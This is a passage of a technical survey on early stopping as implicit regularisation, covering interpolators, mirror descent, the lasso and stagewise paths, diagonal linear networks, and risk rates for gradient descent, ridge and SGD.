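No larger bound can hold for every interpolator. After rescaling the inputs so that $\Sigma$ is the identity, we can construct an interpolator by adding to $w^*$ the shortest vector in the uninformative directions that gives every training example the correct sign. When $d$ is much larger than $n$, the squared length of this correction is at most about $n/d$ times that of $w^*$. The interpolator therefore makes an angle of order $\sqrt{n/d}$ with $w^*$ and has excess classification error of order $n/d$.

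The main conclusion still holds after this correction. If the excess error is at least $c/\ln n$, halving this bound requires squaring the number of examples, so an interpolator needs exponentially many examples to reach a small error. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many if $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\|w^*\|^2$ stays bounded. Both results can apply to the same problem because the lower bound depends on the number of directions in $\Sigma$, not on their variances. An interpolator must use directions of tiny variance to fit the noise, whereas gradient descent barely moves along them before it stops. If all $d$ variances were equal to 1, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ would exceed $n$ and the upper bounds would give no useful guarantee.

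The dimension in this comparison can also grow with the sample size $n$. For a fixed finite-dimensional problem with noisy labels, the data would eventually stop being separable as $n$ increased.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, Wu and colleagues set the eigenvalues to $i^{-2}$, the first 100 true weights to 1 and the rest to 0. The excess logistic risk and excess classification error were both small at a well-chosen stopping time and rose as gradient descent approached interpolation. They conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier does worse than the best interpolator, and that its excess classification error stays above a constant when the eigenvalues decay quickly.

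These results are consistent with the theorems on benign overfitting in classification, which several groups have proved for maximum-margin classifiers since 2019. Those theorems make different assumptions about the covariance and the strength of the signal, and typically require many more dimensions. If $d$ grows like $n^2$, for instance, a lower bound of order $n/d$ shrinks like $1/n$, so it does not rule out benign overfitting. The logistic risk still diverges in such cases, but the classification error can be close to the best possible. In a kernel model with label noise, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that for some kernels the error is lowest at a finite time, while for others it falls until the model interpolates.

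### Gaussian mixtures with flipped labels

Upper bounds for early stopping do not show whether some other method could do much better. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, answer this question for a different model of the data. Each example belongs to one of two classes with equal probability, its input is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ or $-\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and its label is flipped with probability $p<1/2$. The best classifier is linear, with weights $w^*=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. When $p>0$, however, the logistic model cannot represent the true label probabilities, which stay between $p$ and $1-p$, because its predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 far from the boundary.

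Gradient descent stops when the norm of its iterate first reaches $4\|w^*\|$, which is again an oracle rule. Let $z$ minimise the logistic risk among linear models. Buna and colleagues show that $z$ is a multiple of $w^*$ with norm at most $2\|w^*\|$. The factor of 4 therefore ensures that $\|w_T\|\ge2\|z\|$. This implies $\|w_T-z\|\ge\|z\|$, so the basic inequality gives $f(w_T)\le f(z)$. The stopped model thus fits the training data at least as well as $z$, and its norm is below $4\|w^*\|+1$.

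The earlier conversion from logistic risk to classification error takes a square root, which would turn a rate of $n^{-2/3}$ into $n^{-1/3}$. It also measures logistic risk against the best function of any kind, which is not linear when $p>0$, so the bound would not tend to zero. Buna and colleagues prove a new inequality that avoids both problems. For linear models of bounded norm whose logistic risk is close enough to that of $z$, the excess classification error is at most a constant times the excess logistic risk over $z$.

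Their main theorem covers covariances whose eigenvalues decay quickly and without large gaps. Let $N(\eta)$ be the number of eigenvalues that are at least $\eta$. The total of all eigenvalues below $\eta$ must be at most a constant times $\eta N(\eta)$. The excess classification error of early-stopped gradient descent is then of the order of the value $\eta$ at which

$$N(\eta)=n\eta .$$

If the eigenvalues fall like $i^{-2a}$ with $a>1/2$, then $N(\eta)$ is of order $\eta^{-1/(2a)}$, and the rate is $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$. If they decay exponentially, the rate is $(\ln n)/n$. For every classification method, linear or not, there is some $\mu$ with $\|\Sigma^{-1}\mu\|$ bounded for which the expected excess error is at least of the same order. Early stopping is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate.

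Interpolators do much worse than this rate when $d$ is only slightly larger than $n$. Buna and colleagues prove that every linear interpolator has excess classification error of at least order $n/d$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$, and hence at least order $1/\ln n$ when $d$ is of order $n\ln n$. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they do not assume that the true score depends on only a few directions, which matters because the hardest choices of $\mu$ for the minimax bound need not satisfy that assumption.

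Simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% flipped labels agreed with the theory. The excess error first fell and then rose during training, for both polynomial and exponential decay of the eigenvalues. As $n$ varied, the error at the oracle stopping time closely followed the predicted rates. Finding a stopping rule that uses only the data remains an open problem in this setting, partly because training minimises the logistic loss while the theorem is about classification error.

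The upper bound holds for any model with norm below $4\|w^*\|+1$ and training error no higher than that of $z$, not only for early-stopped models. The norm-constrained estimator with $R=4\|w^*\|$ satisfies both conditions, so it achieves the same optimal rate. The proof thus follows the plan Koehler and colleagues proposed in 2021, and the basic inequality's factor of 2 does not affect the rate.

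## Algorithms that follow the paths of other norms

Gradient descent from zero keeps the Euclidean norm of the weights small, but other algorithms keep other norms small. On the single training example from the first section, with input $(1,2)$ and label 5, gradient descent ends at $(1,2)$, the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, ends at $(0,\,2.5)$, the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute weights). Sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, ends at $(1.67,\,1.67)$, the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute weight).

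The parameterisation matters as much as the algorithm. Suppose we write each weight as $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, start every $u_i$ and $v_i$ at 0.001, and run ordinary gradient descent on them. The weights then end at about $(0.002,\,2.499)$, close to the endpoint of coordinate descent.

These endpoints do not determine what happens when training stops early. The optimisation path coincides with the regularisation path of the corresponding norm in some cases and is only close to it in others. For general norms, the theorems compare only the risks.

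### Mirror descent

Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by replacing squared Euclidean distance with a distance built from a convex function $\phi$, the potential. The Bregman divergence of $\phi$ is

$$D_\phi(z,w)=\phi(z)-\phi(w)-\langle\nabla\phi(w),\,z-w\rangle,$$

the height of $\phi$ at $z$ above its tangent at $w$. It is never negative, but in general it is not symmetric. Each step of mirror descent applies the gradient to $\nabla\phi(w)$ instead of to $w$:

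$$\nabla\phi(w_{k+1})=\nabla\phi(w_k)-\eta\nabla f(w_k).$$

With $\phi(w)=\frac12\|w\|^2$, the divergence is half the squared distance and the update is gradient descent.

The basic inequality carries over. With $f$ again the training error, halved for squared loss, and $t$ the total training time, Paik and colleagues prove that

$$f(w_T)-f(z)\le\frac1t\Big(D_\phi(z,w_0)-D_\phi(z,w_T)\Big).$$

Here $f$ must be convex and smooth, $\phi$ must be strongly convex in the same norm, and the steps must be small enough. The proof follows the Euclidean one, with divergences in place of squared distances.

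The matching explicit method minimises $f(w)+\lambda D_\phi(w,w_0)$. Setting the gradient to zero shows that its solution $u$ satisfies

$$\nabla\phi(u)=\nabla\phi(w_0)-\frac1\lambda\nabla f(u).$$

As with ridge, this is a single step that uses the gradient at the endpoint, so the potential and the starting point together determine which penalty early stopping resembles.

### Exponentiated gradient descent

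Suppose the weights must be non-negative and add up to one, as when we average the predictions of $p$ existing models. The potential $\phi(w)=\sum_jw_j\ln w_j$ suits this case. Its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_jz_j\ln(z_j/w_j)$. With this potential, mirror descent becomes exponentiated gradient descent, where each step multiplies $w_j$ by $e^{-\eta\,\partial_jf(w)}$ and then rescales the weights to add up to one.

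Stopping and penalising give identical paths if the training error is linear in the weights. This happens when, instead of averaging the models, we pick one at random with probabilities $w_j$. If model $j$ has training error $c_j$, the expected training error is $\sum_jc_jw_j$, whose gradient never changes. It then makes no difference whether a method follows the gradient along the way or uses its final value. Starting from weights $w_{0,j}$, both methods give

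$$w_j\ \propto\ w_{0,j}\,e^{-tc_j},\qquad \lambda=\frac1t,$$

for any step size. With three models whose training errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and equal starting weights, the probabilities at $t=10$ are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Bayesian statisticians know this distribution as the Gibbs posterior.

If we average the predictions instead, the gradient of the squared or logistic loss depends on the weights, and the two paths no longer coincide. The general guarantees on the distance between them are weak. In the Euclidean case, the two penalties in Paik and colleagues' envelope differed by a factor of 4. For exponentiated gradient descent the factor is $2p+2$, or about 2,000 with 1,000 models. A version with an $\ell_1$ penalty reduces it to order $\ln p$ once the weights have moved away from their uniform starting values. Paik and colleagues' experiments suggest that the larger factor is far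 too pessimistic.

They prove that, at a suitable stopping time, the excess risk over the best average within divergence $b$ of the starting weights is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{b\ln p/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. This bound depends on the number of models, $p$, only through its logarithm, whereas their bound for gradient descent grows like $\sqrt p$ for typical inputs. Their bound for the penalised solution is twice as large, but this does not show that stopping is better, because the penalised solution also satisfies the basic inequality at $\lambda=1/t$ and the same proof would remove the factor of two.

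### Comparing risks without comparing paths

Squared loss allows a sharper argument for any potential. In the limit of small steps,

$$-\frac{d}{dt}D_\phi(z,w_t)=\langle\nabla f(w_t),\,w_t-z\rangle .$$

The basic inequality bounds the right-hand side using convexity. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2020), in *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent*, instead compute it exactly. In the notation used here, it equals

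$$\frac12\Big[\hat L(w_t)-\hat L(z)+\frac1n\|X(w_t-z)\|^2\Big].$$

While the bracket exceeds some small $\varepsilon>0$, the divergence from $z$ falls at a rate of at least $\varepsilon/2$. Since the divergence cannot become negative, the bracket must drop to $\varepsilon$ by time $2D_\phi(z,w_0)/\varepsilon$. At that moment the model is no further from $z$ than it was at the start, and

$$\hat L(w_t)+\frac1n\|X(w_t-z)\|^2\le\hat L(z)+\varepsilon .$$

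The extra squared term limits overfitting. If the model's predictions differ from those of $z$, its training error must be lower than that of $z$ by at least the mean squared difference, up to $\varepsilon$. Only a model that correlates strongly with the noise can achieve this.

To turn this into a bound on risk, Vaškevičius and colleagues use the offset Rademacher complexity of a set of functions $g$, which is the expected value of

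$$\sup_g\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2\epsilon_i\,g(x_i)-c\,g(x_i)^2\big)$$

over random signs $\epsilon_i=\pm1$. The first term rewards functions that fit random signs, and the second subtracts a cost for large values. Let $z$ be the best model in some reference class, and let $g$ range over the differences between $z$ and the models with $D_\phi(z,w)\le D_\phi(z,w_0)$. If labels and predictions are bounded, the expected excess risk over $z$ is at most a constant times the expected complexity, plus $\varepsilon$. This holds on fresh inputs, even if no linear model is correct. The stopping rule is again an oracle rule.

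The theorem does not place the stopped model near any constrained solution. In the Euclidean case, the condition on the divergence is $\|w-z\|\le\|z\|$, which defines a ball. For other potentials, the set can be non-convex, and its centre and radius are unknown. Vaškevičius and colleagues therefore conclude that, in general, no practical constrained problem has the stopped models as its solutions.

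The choice of potential can change the risk considerably. One simulation used 200 examples with 100 features, ten of which had true weights of $\pm1$, and noise of variance 25. With a potential that favours sparse weights, the lowest excess risk during training was nearly ten times smaller than with gradient descent.

Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini (2025), in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression*, directly compare the risk of early stopping with that of constrained least squares. They take a convex body $K$ with zero in its interior, such as the unit ball of a norm, and assume that the true weights lie in $\tau K$, a copy of $K$ scaled by $\tau$. Constrained least squares minimises the training error over $\tau K$. The potential must approximate the square of the Minkowski functional, which for a point $w$ is the smallest factor by which $K$ must be scaled to contain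 $w$. If $K$ is the unit ball of a norm, this functional is the norm itself. A constant $c_a$ measures the quality of the approximation, and every convex body has a suitable potential with $c_a=4$.

Under these conditions the stopped model lies in a copy of $\tau K$ at most $3c_a$ times larger. For continuous training time and an oracle stopping time, they prove

$$\sup_{\beta^*\in\tau K}\mathbb E\big[\text{error of mirror descent}\big]\ \le\ 84\,C\,c_a\sup_{\beta^*\in\tau K}\mathbb E\big[\text{error of constrained least squares}\big],$$

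where the error is the mean squared prediction error at the training inputs and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The constant $C$ measures how closely a standard upper bound matches the true error of constrained least squares. It stays moderate for many common classes of models, but not for every convex body.

This result concerns rates, not practical accuracy. As stated, the theorem requires a quantity called the critical radius to be at least $(644/3)^2$, or about 46,000. The square of this radius is at most $4n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the theorem applies only with more than 500 million examples. Wegel and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and the two methods had similar errors in their simulations on six random convex bodies.

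The comparison also uses the worst $\beta^*$ for each method separately, so either method may do better at a particular $\beta^*$. In one simulated problem, with a limit on the $\ell_{3/2}$ norm, optimally stopped mirror descent had a lower error than constrained least squares. The proof cannot show such an advantage, because the same quantity bounds the error of both methods.

### Coordinate descent, boosting and the lasso

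For the $\ell_1$ norm we can compare the paths themselves. The lasso minimises $f(w)+\lambda\|w\|_1$. Let $c_j=-\partial_jf(w)$, which for squared loss is the average product of feature $j$ with the current residuals. A lasso solution must satisfy

$$|c_j|\le\lambda\ \text{ for every }j,\qquad c_j=\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j)\ \text{ if }w_j\ne0 .$$

All features with nonzero weights are therefore tied for the largest $|c_j|$.

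Forward stagewise regression, a form of coordinate descent, also produces such ties. At each step it finds the feature with the largest $|c_j|$ and changes its weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $c_j$. This reduces $|c_j|$ until another feature's is equally large, after which the algorithm alternates between them. Boosting works in the same way when the features are decision trees. The forward stagewise path resembles the lasso's, and *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie et al., 2004) derives both from a single algorithm. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (Hastie, Taylor et al., 2007) recounts that this resemblance prompted the earlier paper.

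The lasso moves the tied weights in the direction of the least-squares fit to the residuals, which can push a weight back towards zero. Stagewise regression can move a weight only in the direction of the sign of $c_j$, so it uses the best fit that respects those signs. The paths therefore coincide if every weight on the lasso path moves in only one direction.

Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, credits Efron and colleagues with a sufficient condition for the lasso and stagewise paths to coincide. For every subset of the features, each diagonal entry of the inverse of the subset's covariance matrix must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Uncorrelated features satisfy this condition, and so do any two features of equal variance. This is why the two paths coincide in Friedman and Popescu's example, despite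 a covariance of 0.9.

With three features, the lasso and stagewise regression can follow different paths. Suppose each feature has variance 1, each pair has covariance $-0.4$, and their covariances with the label are 1, 1 and $-1.5$. The least-squares solution is $(1.43,\,1.43,\,-0.36)$. The third feature enters first on both paths, and its weight reaches $-0.83$ before the other two enter. The lasso then moves the third weight steadily back to $-0.36$ as the other two grow. Stagewise regression leaves it at $-0.83$ until the first two weights reach 0.95, when the third feature's covariance with the residual, $c_3$, has become positive and as large as the other two. The paths meet again at the least-squares solution.

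Hastie and colleagues describe the stagewise path as a monotone lasso. If we split each weight into a positive and a negative part, the algorithm never reduces either part. In the example, the third weight ends with a positive part of $0.48$ and a negative part of $0.83$. The lasso lowers the training error as fast as possible per unit of $\ell_1$ norm, while stagewise regression does so per unit of $\ell_1$ distance travelled. Stopping stagewise regression early therefore limits the length of the path, which equals the norm only if no weight reverses direction.

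### How a difference of squares favours sparse weights

Gradient descent can also follow an $\ell_1$ path if we write each weight as $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and train $u$ and $v$, starting both from the same small value $\alpha$. The predictions of this model, called a diagonal linear network, are still linear in the input, but the training error is no longer convex in the parameters.

Let $g_i=\partial_if(w)$. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the parameters is

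$$\dot u_i=-2u_ig_i,\qquad \dot v_i=2v_ig_i .$$

Whatever factor multiplies $u_i$ therefore divides $v_i$, and the product $u_iv_i$ stays at $\alpha^2$. It follows that $u_i^2+v_i^2=\sqrt{w_i^2+4\alpha^4}$, so

$$\dot w_i=-4\sqrt{w_i^2+4\alpha^4}\;g_i .$$

A weight changes at a rate roughly proportional to its size. Near zero it grows like $\alpha^2e^{4|g_i|t}$, so a small difference in gradients becomes a large difference in weights.

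Suppose two uncorrelated features of variance 1 have least-squares weights of 1 and 0.5, and $\alpha=0.001$. When the first weight reaches 0.5, at $t\approx3.5$, the second is only about 0.001. With ordinary gradient flow on $w$, the second weight would be 0.25 when the first reached 0.5. The second weight gets halfway to its final value at $t\approx6.6$, after the first has finished growing. Stopping after the first weight has grown but before the second does gives a model with effectively one nonzero weight, fitted almost without shrinkage.

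The initial size $\alpha$ controls this effect. Integrating the equations for $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives

$$w_i(t)=-2\alpha^2\sinh\Big(4\int_0^tg_i\Big),$$

which is mirror descent on $w$ in continuous time with the potential

$$\phi(w)=\frac14\sum_i\Big(w_i\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}-\sqrt{w_i^2+4\alpha^4}\Big).$$

When $\alpha$ is large, this function is close to a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ plus a constant, and training the network behaves like ordinary gradient descent. As $\alpha$ tends to zero, the function's leading term becomes $\frac12\ln(1/\alpha)\,\|w\|_1$.

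Up to a constant factor, this potential is the hyperbolic entropy that Vaškevičius and colleagues used in their 2020 simulation. If the true weights have $\ell_1$ norm at most $\tau$ and the features are bounded, their theorem gives an error at the training inputs of order $\tau(\ln p)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$. Wegel and colleagues removed the excess logarithmic factor by squaring a slightly adjusted version of the potential. With this change, early stopping attains the same rate as the lasso, and no method has a better rate on the hardest inputs.

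### Sparse recovery

In an earlier paper, Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019), in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, proved that the difference of squares can recover sparse weights from noisy data. They assume that only $k$ of the $p$ true weights are nonzero and that the inputs have the restricted isometry property,

$$(1-\delta)\|w\|_2^2\le\frac1n\|Xw\|_2^2\le(1+\delta)\|w\|_2^2$$

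for every $w$ with at most $k+1$ nonzero entries. Small groups of features are then nearly uncorrelated. The constant $\delta$ must be at most of order $1/\sqrt k$, up to a logarithmic factor.

With a small enough $\alpha$, a constant step size $\eta$ and a suitable stopping time, gradient descent then achieves

$$\|w_T-\beta^*\|_2^2\lesssim\frac{k\sigma^2\ln p}{n}$$

with high probability. The optimal order is $k\sigma^2\ln(p/k)/n$, which is the same when $k$ is much smaller than $p$. Without noise, the squared error can be as small as desired if $\alpha$ is small enough. The proof tracks two groups of weights that both grow exponentially. Stopping must come after the true features have grown and before the irrelevant ones, driven by noise, exceed $\sqrt\alpha$.

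The quantity $\eta T/\ln(1/\alpha)$ plays the role of $1/\lambda$ in the lasso. At the optimal stopping time, it is of order $\sqrt n/(\sigma\sqrt{\ln p})$, the inverse of the usual lasso penalty. The required training time therefore grows only logarithmically in $1/\alpha$ as the starting value $\alpha$ shrinks.

If every nonzero true weight is large compared with the noise, the error bound for gradient descent improves to order $k\sigma^2\ln k/n$, which does not depend on $p$. The lasso shrinks even these large weights by an amount that grows with $\ln p$. In simulations with 500 examples, 10,000 features and 25 nonzero weights, gradient descent came close to least squares restricted to the true features, and the lasso did not. Because the two methods differ in error, the optimisation path cannot be identical to the lasso path.

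The restriction on $\delta$ is a weakness because, for random inputs, it requires the number of examples to grow roughly like $k^2$ instead of $k$. Based on simulations, Vaškevičius and colleagues suspect that the restriction is necessary only for their proof, and that correlated features cause less trouble than the theorem suggests.

### The average of the path is the lasso

Berthier found the missing connection by averaging the weights over training time. He writes each weight as a product $uv$, which is also a difference of squares because $uv=\big(\frac{u+v}2\big)^2-\big(\frac{u-v}2\big)^2$. For squared loss the gradient is linear in the weights, apart from a constant, so its integral over time depends only on the average weights $\bar w(t)$:

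$$\int_0^tg_i=t\,\partial_if(\bar w(t)).$$

Now let $\alpha$ tend to zero. The weights stay bounded, so the formula with $\sinh$ implies that $4\big|\int_0^tg_i\big|$ cannot exceed about $2\ln(1/\alpha)$. Hence

$$|\partial_if(\bar w(t))|\le\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t},$$

up to an error that vanishes with $\alpha$. A weight can be visibly different from zero only when it reaches this limit. These are almost the lasso's conditions for $\bar w(t)$. They can fail only if a weight grows and later returns to zero or changes sign, because its average then remains nonzero while its gradient moves away from the limit.

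Berthier's theorem rules this out by assuming that each coordinate of the lasso solution divided by $\lambda$ is monotonic as $\lambda$ falls. The lasso objective of the averaged weights then converges to its minimum at every fixed $\lambda$. This assumption is weaker than the one for stagewise regression. The three-feature example satisfies it, even though its third lasso weight reverses direction. The table shows the first two weights, which are equal, followed by the third. For stagewise regression, $\lambda$ is the largest $|c_j|$, and for the network the values are limits as $\alpha$ tends to zero.

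| $\lambda$ | Lasso and averaged network | Stagewise regression | Network at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −0.50 | 0, −0.50 | 0, −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.36, −0.71 | 0.28, −0.83 | 1.43, −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.21, −0.43 | 0.94, −0.83 | 1.43, −0.36 |
| 0 | 1.43, −0.36 | 1.43, −0.36 | 1.43, −0.36 |

Without averaging, the network jumps from zero to the least-squares fit on the third feature alone ($-1.5$), and then to the full solution. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that gradient flow generally behaves this way as $\alpha$ vanishes, jumping between saddle points of the training loss until it reaches the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. The sequence of jumps resembles the algorithm for the lasso path. These jumps explain why early stopping can select features without shrinking their weights. Obtaining the lasso solution itself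 requires averaging the iterates.

If Berthier's assumption fails, the match is only approximate. A second theorem bounds the gap in the lasso objective by an unspecified constant times a measure of how far the path departs from the assumption. The bound shrinks again if the path stops departing from the assumption and training continues. Among 1,000 random problems with three examples and four features, 76% satisfied the assumption. In the examples he plotted, the starting weights were of order $10^{-5}$ and the averaged network's objective was within 4% of the minimum. The gap was about ten times smaller when the assumption held.

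### Sign gradient descent

Sign gradient descent moves every weight at the same speed, in the direction that lowers the training error. Allerbo (2023), in *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, proves that for uncorrelated features and very small steps, each weight at time $t$ has size $\min(t,|\hat w_i|)$, where $\hat w_i$ is its least-squares value. These weights are exactly the least-squares solution under the constraint $\|w\|_\infty\le t$. Allerbo also notes that Adam and RMSProp reduce to the same algorithm for infinitesimal steps.

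For correlated features he argues that the paths should remain similar by continuity, unless the correlations are very large, but he gives no bound. The size of the correlation alone does not determine whether the paths coincide. In Friedman and Popescu's example, with a correlation of 0.9, they still do. They differ when the variances are 1 and 0.2, the covariance is 0.4 (a correlation of 0.89), and the least-squares solution is $(2,-1)$. At $t=1.25$, sign gradient descent is at $(1.25,\,0.75)$ and the constrained solution is at $(1.25,\,0.50)$, because the constrained solution's second weight falls twice as fast as the first rises, and sign gradient descent cannot move one weight faster than another.

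## Risk bounds for early-stopped regression and rules for when to stop

### Bias and variance over training time

Knowing that gradient descent stays close to ridge does not tell us whether either method is accurate. For squared loss and fixed inputs, adding up the squared bias and variance of gradient flow over all directions gives its expected squared prediction error at the training inputs after time $t$:

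$$\underbrace{\sum_i s_i\,e^{-2ts_i}(\beta_i^*)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\big(1-e^{-ts_i}\big)^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The same formula holds for kernel regression, where the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Every bias term falls during training and every variance term rises. If all $n$ eigenvalues are positive, the variance tends to $\sigma^2$, because the model eventually interpolates the labels and so reproduces their noise.

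The function $se^{-2ts}$ is at most $1/(2et)$, so the squared bias is at most $\|\beta^*\|^2/(2et)$. The variance depends on $1-e^{-ts_i}$, which lies between $\frac12\min\{1,ts_i\}$ and $\min\{1,ts_i\}$, so each direction with $s_i$ above $1/t$ adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$, and weaker directions add much less.

### The best stopping time under a power law

To turn these bounds into a rate, we need to know how quickly the eigenvalues decay and how the signal is spread across the directions. Suppose $s_i=i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, and

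$$\sum_i s_i^{1-2r}(\beta_i^*)^2\le1$$

for some $r\ge0$. The second assumption is called a source condition. At $r=0$ it only limits the variance of the signal, and at $r=\frac12$ it limits the norm $\|\beta^*\|$. Larger values of $r$ force the signal to lie mostly in strong directions, which for typical kernels means that the true function is smoother.

Under the source condition, the squared bias is at most the largest value of $s^{2r}e^{-2ts}$, which is $(r/et)^{2r}$. About $t^{1/a}$ directions have eigenvalues above $1/t$, and the weaker ones together add a similar amount of variance. The total error is therefore of order

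$$t^{-2r}+\frac{\sigma^2t^{1/a}}{n}.$$

For fixed $\sigma$, the two terms balance at

$$t=n^{a/(1+2ar)},\qquad\text{where the error is of order}\qquad n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)} .$$

Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent attains this rate on random inputs for every $a>1$ and $r\ge0$, and that no method has a better worst-case rate. This is an oracle guarantee, because the stopping time depends on $a$ and $r$.

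The following table uses $a=2$, $r=\frac12$, $\sigma=1$ and $n=1{,}000$. The bias column gives the upper limit $1/(2et)$.

| Time $t$ | Squared bias, at most | Variance | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0263 | 0.0022 | 0.0285 |
| 50 | 0.0037 | 0.0068 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0323 | 0.0325 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best of these times is $t=50$, when gradient descent has fitted only about a dozen directions' worth of the noise. The expected training error is then between 0.98 and 0.99, barely below the noise floor of 1. As $n$ grows, the fraction of noise fitted at the best time shrinks to zero. These rates are therefore of little use for understanding near-interpolators, such as models whose training error is half the noise floor. Such models can be optimal only when the eigenvalues decay slowly or the dimension grows with $n$.

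### Saturation

Ridge attains the same rate as gradient descent for $r\le1$, but a smoother signal does not improve its worst-case rate any further. In a direction with eigenvalue $s$, ridge leaves a fraction $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$ of the signal unfitted. When $\lambda$ is small, a strong direction therefore contributes a squared bias of about

$$\frac{\lambda^2(\beta_i^*)^2}{s_i}.$$

Ridge regression's squared bias in the strong directions is of order $\lambda^2$, however little signal lies in the weak directions. Balancing this against the variance of order $\lambda^{-1/a}/n$ gives the rate $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$, which is optimal for $r=1$. Gradient flow avoids this limit because its bias in the strong directions shrinks exponentially.

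This limit on ridge, the saturation effect, was a conjecture for decades, based on upper bounds and practical experience. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves that no choice of penalty can beat this rate for sufficiently smooth functions.

### When ridge is worse, and by how much

Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent with ridge on a large family of linear models with random inputs. They show that for every problem in the family, every sample size and every penalty $\lambda\ge0$, there is a stopping time at which the expected excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge. The expectation is over the noise and the signal, and the result holds with high probability over the inputs. This rules out ridge being much better on some individual problem in the family, which a comparison of worst-case rates does not.

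Their proof compares risk bounds. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the input covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\beta_i^*$ now be the true weight along its $i$-th eigenvector. Earlier work by Tsigler and Bartlett showed that the excess risk of ridge is, up to constant factors,

$$\tilde\lambda^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{(\beta_i^*)^2}{\mu_i}+\sum_{i>k}\mu_i(\beta_i^*)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(k+\frac1{\tilde\lambda^2}\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2\Big),\qquad \tilde\lambda=\lambda+\frac1n\sum_{i>k}\mu_i .$$

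Here $k$, the number of strong directions, is the smallest $k$ for which $\tilde\lambda$ is at least a constant times $\mu_{k+1}$. The sum in $\tilde\lambda$ is the extra penalty that many weak directions impose on the strong ones. Wu and colleagues prove that the same expression, with $1/t$ in place of $\lambda$, is an upper bound for gradient descent. Setting $t=1/\lambda$ therefore gives the comparison whenever the variance term is small. When it is large, ridge is inaccurate, so they choose $t=0$, which gives the zero model. Its excess risk is the signal variance, which they assume is at most a constant times the noise variance.

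The theorem also requires the linear model to be correct. The inputs' coordinates along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, rescaled to unit variance, must be independent and have light tails. The result averages over true weights whose coordinates along those eigenvectors are uncorrelated. Unlike in Ali and colleagues' bound of 1.69, these coordinates may have different variances, so most of the signal can lie in strong directions. However, the theorem's constant is unspecified and may be larger than 1.69.

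The converse fails because, for $r>1$, there are power-law problems on which ridge has a worse rate than early stopping, even with the best penalty. With $a=2$ and $r=2$, the rates are $n^{-4/5}$ for ridge and $n^{-8/9}$ for gradient descent. If the constants were equal, ridge's error with a million examples would be 3.4 times that of gradient descent. As $r$ increases, this ratio approaches $n^{1/5}$, or about 16 for the same $n$. Saturation therefore matters in theory, but a user may not notice it on moderately sized datasets.

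### One pass through the data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes each step using the gradient on a single example. One-pass SGD uses each example once, so its training time cannot exceed the step size times $n$. Wu and colleagues study a version that halves the step size at regular intervals, which reduces the maximum time to order $n/\ln n$. When $r<(a-1)/(2a)$, the best stopping time, $n^{a/(1+2ar)}$, is larger than $n$, so one-pass SGD cannot reach it and has a worse rate than gradient descent. The table gives the power of $1/n$ in each worst-case error rate for $a=2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

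| Smoothness $r$ | Best time $t$ | Gradient descent | Ridge | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | $n^{4/3}$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | $n^{2/3}$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | $n^{2/5}$ | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | $n^{2/9}$ | 8/9 | 4/5 | 8/9 |

For any problem whose eigenvalues decay quickly and without large gaps, gradient descent at its best stopping time is at most a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD. Buna and colleagues used the same eigenvalue condition for Gaussian mixtures, and exact power laws with $a>1$ satisfy it. Wu and colleagues again assume that the signal's variance is at most a constant times the noise variance.

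Without the condition, SGD can have lower excess risk than early-stopped gradient descent. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with one direction of variance $n^{-0.9}$, which contains all the signal, and at least $n^2-1$ directions of variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the total number of directions. The weak directions have a total variance of about 1, so they act like a penalty of $1/n$ on the strong one. Even with no noise and unlimited training, gradient descent leaves a fraction of about $n^{-0.1}$ of the signal unfitted. Its excess risk is therefore at least of order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time. SGD's excess risk is of order $(\ln n)/n$, because each step uses an example that the weak directions have not already helped to fit.

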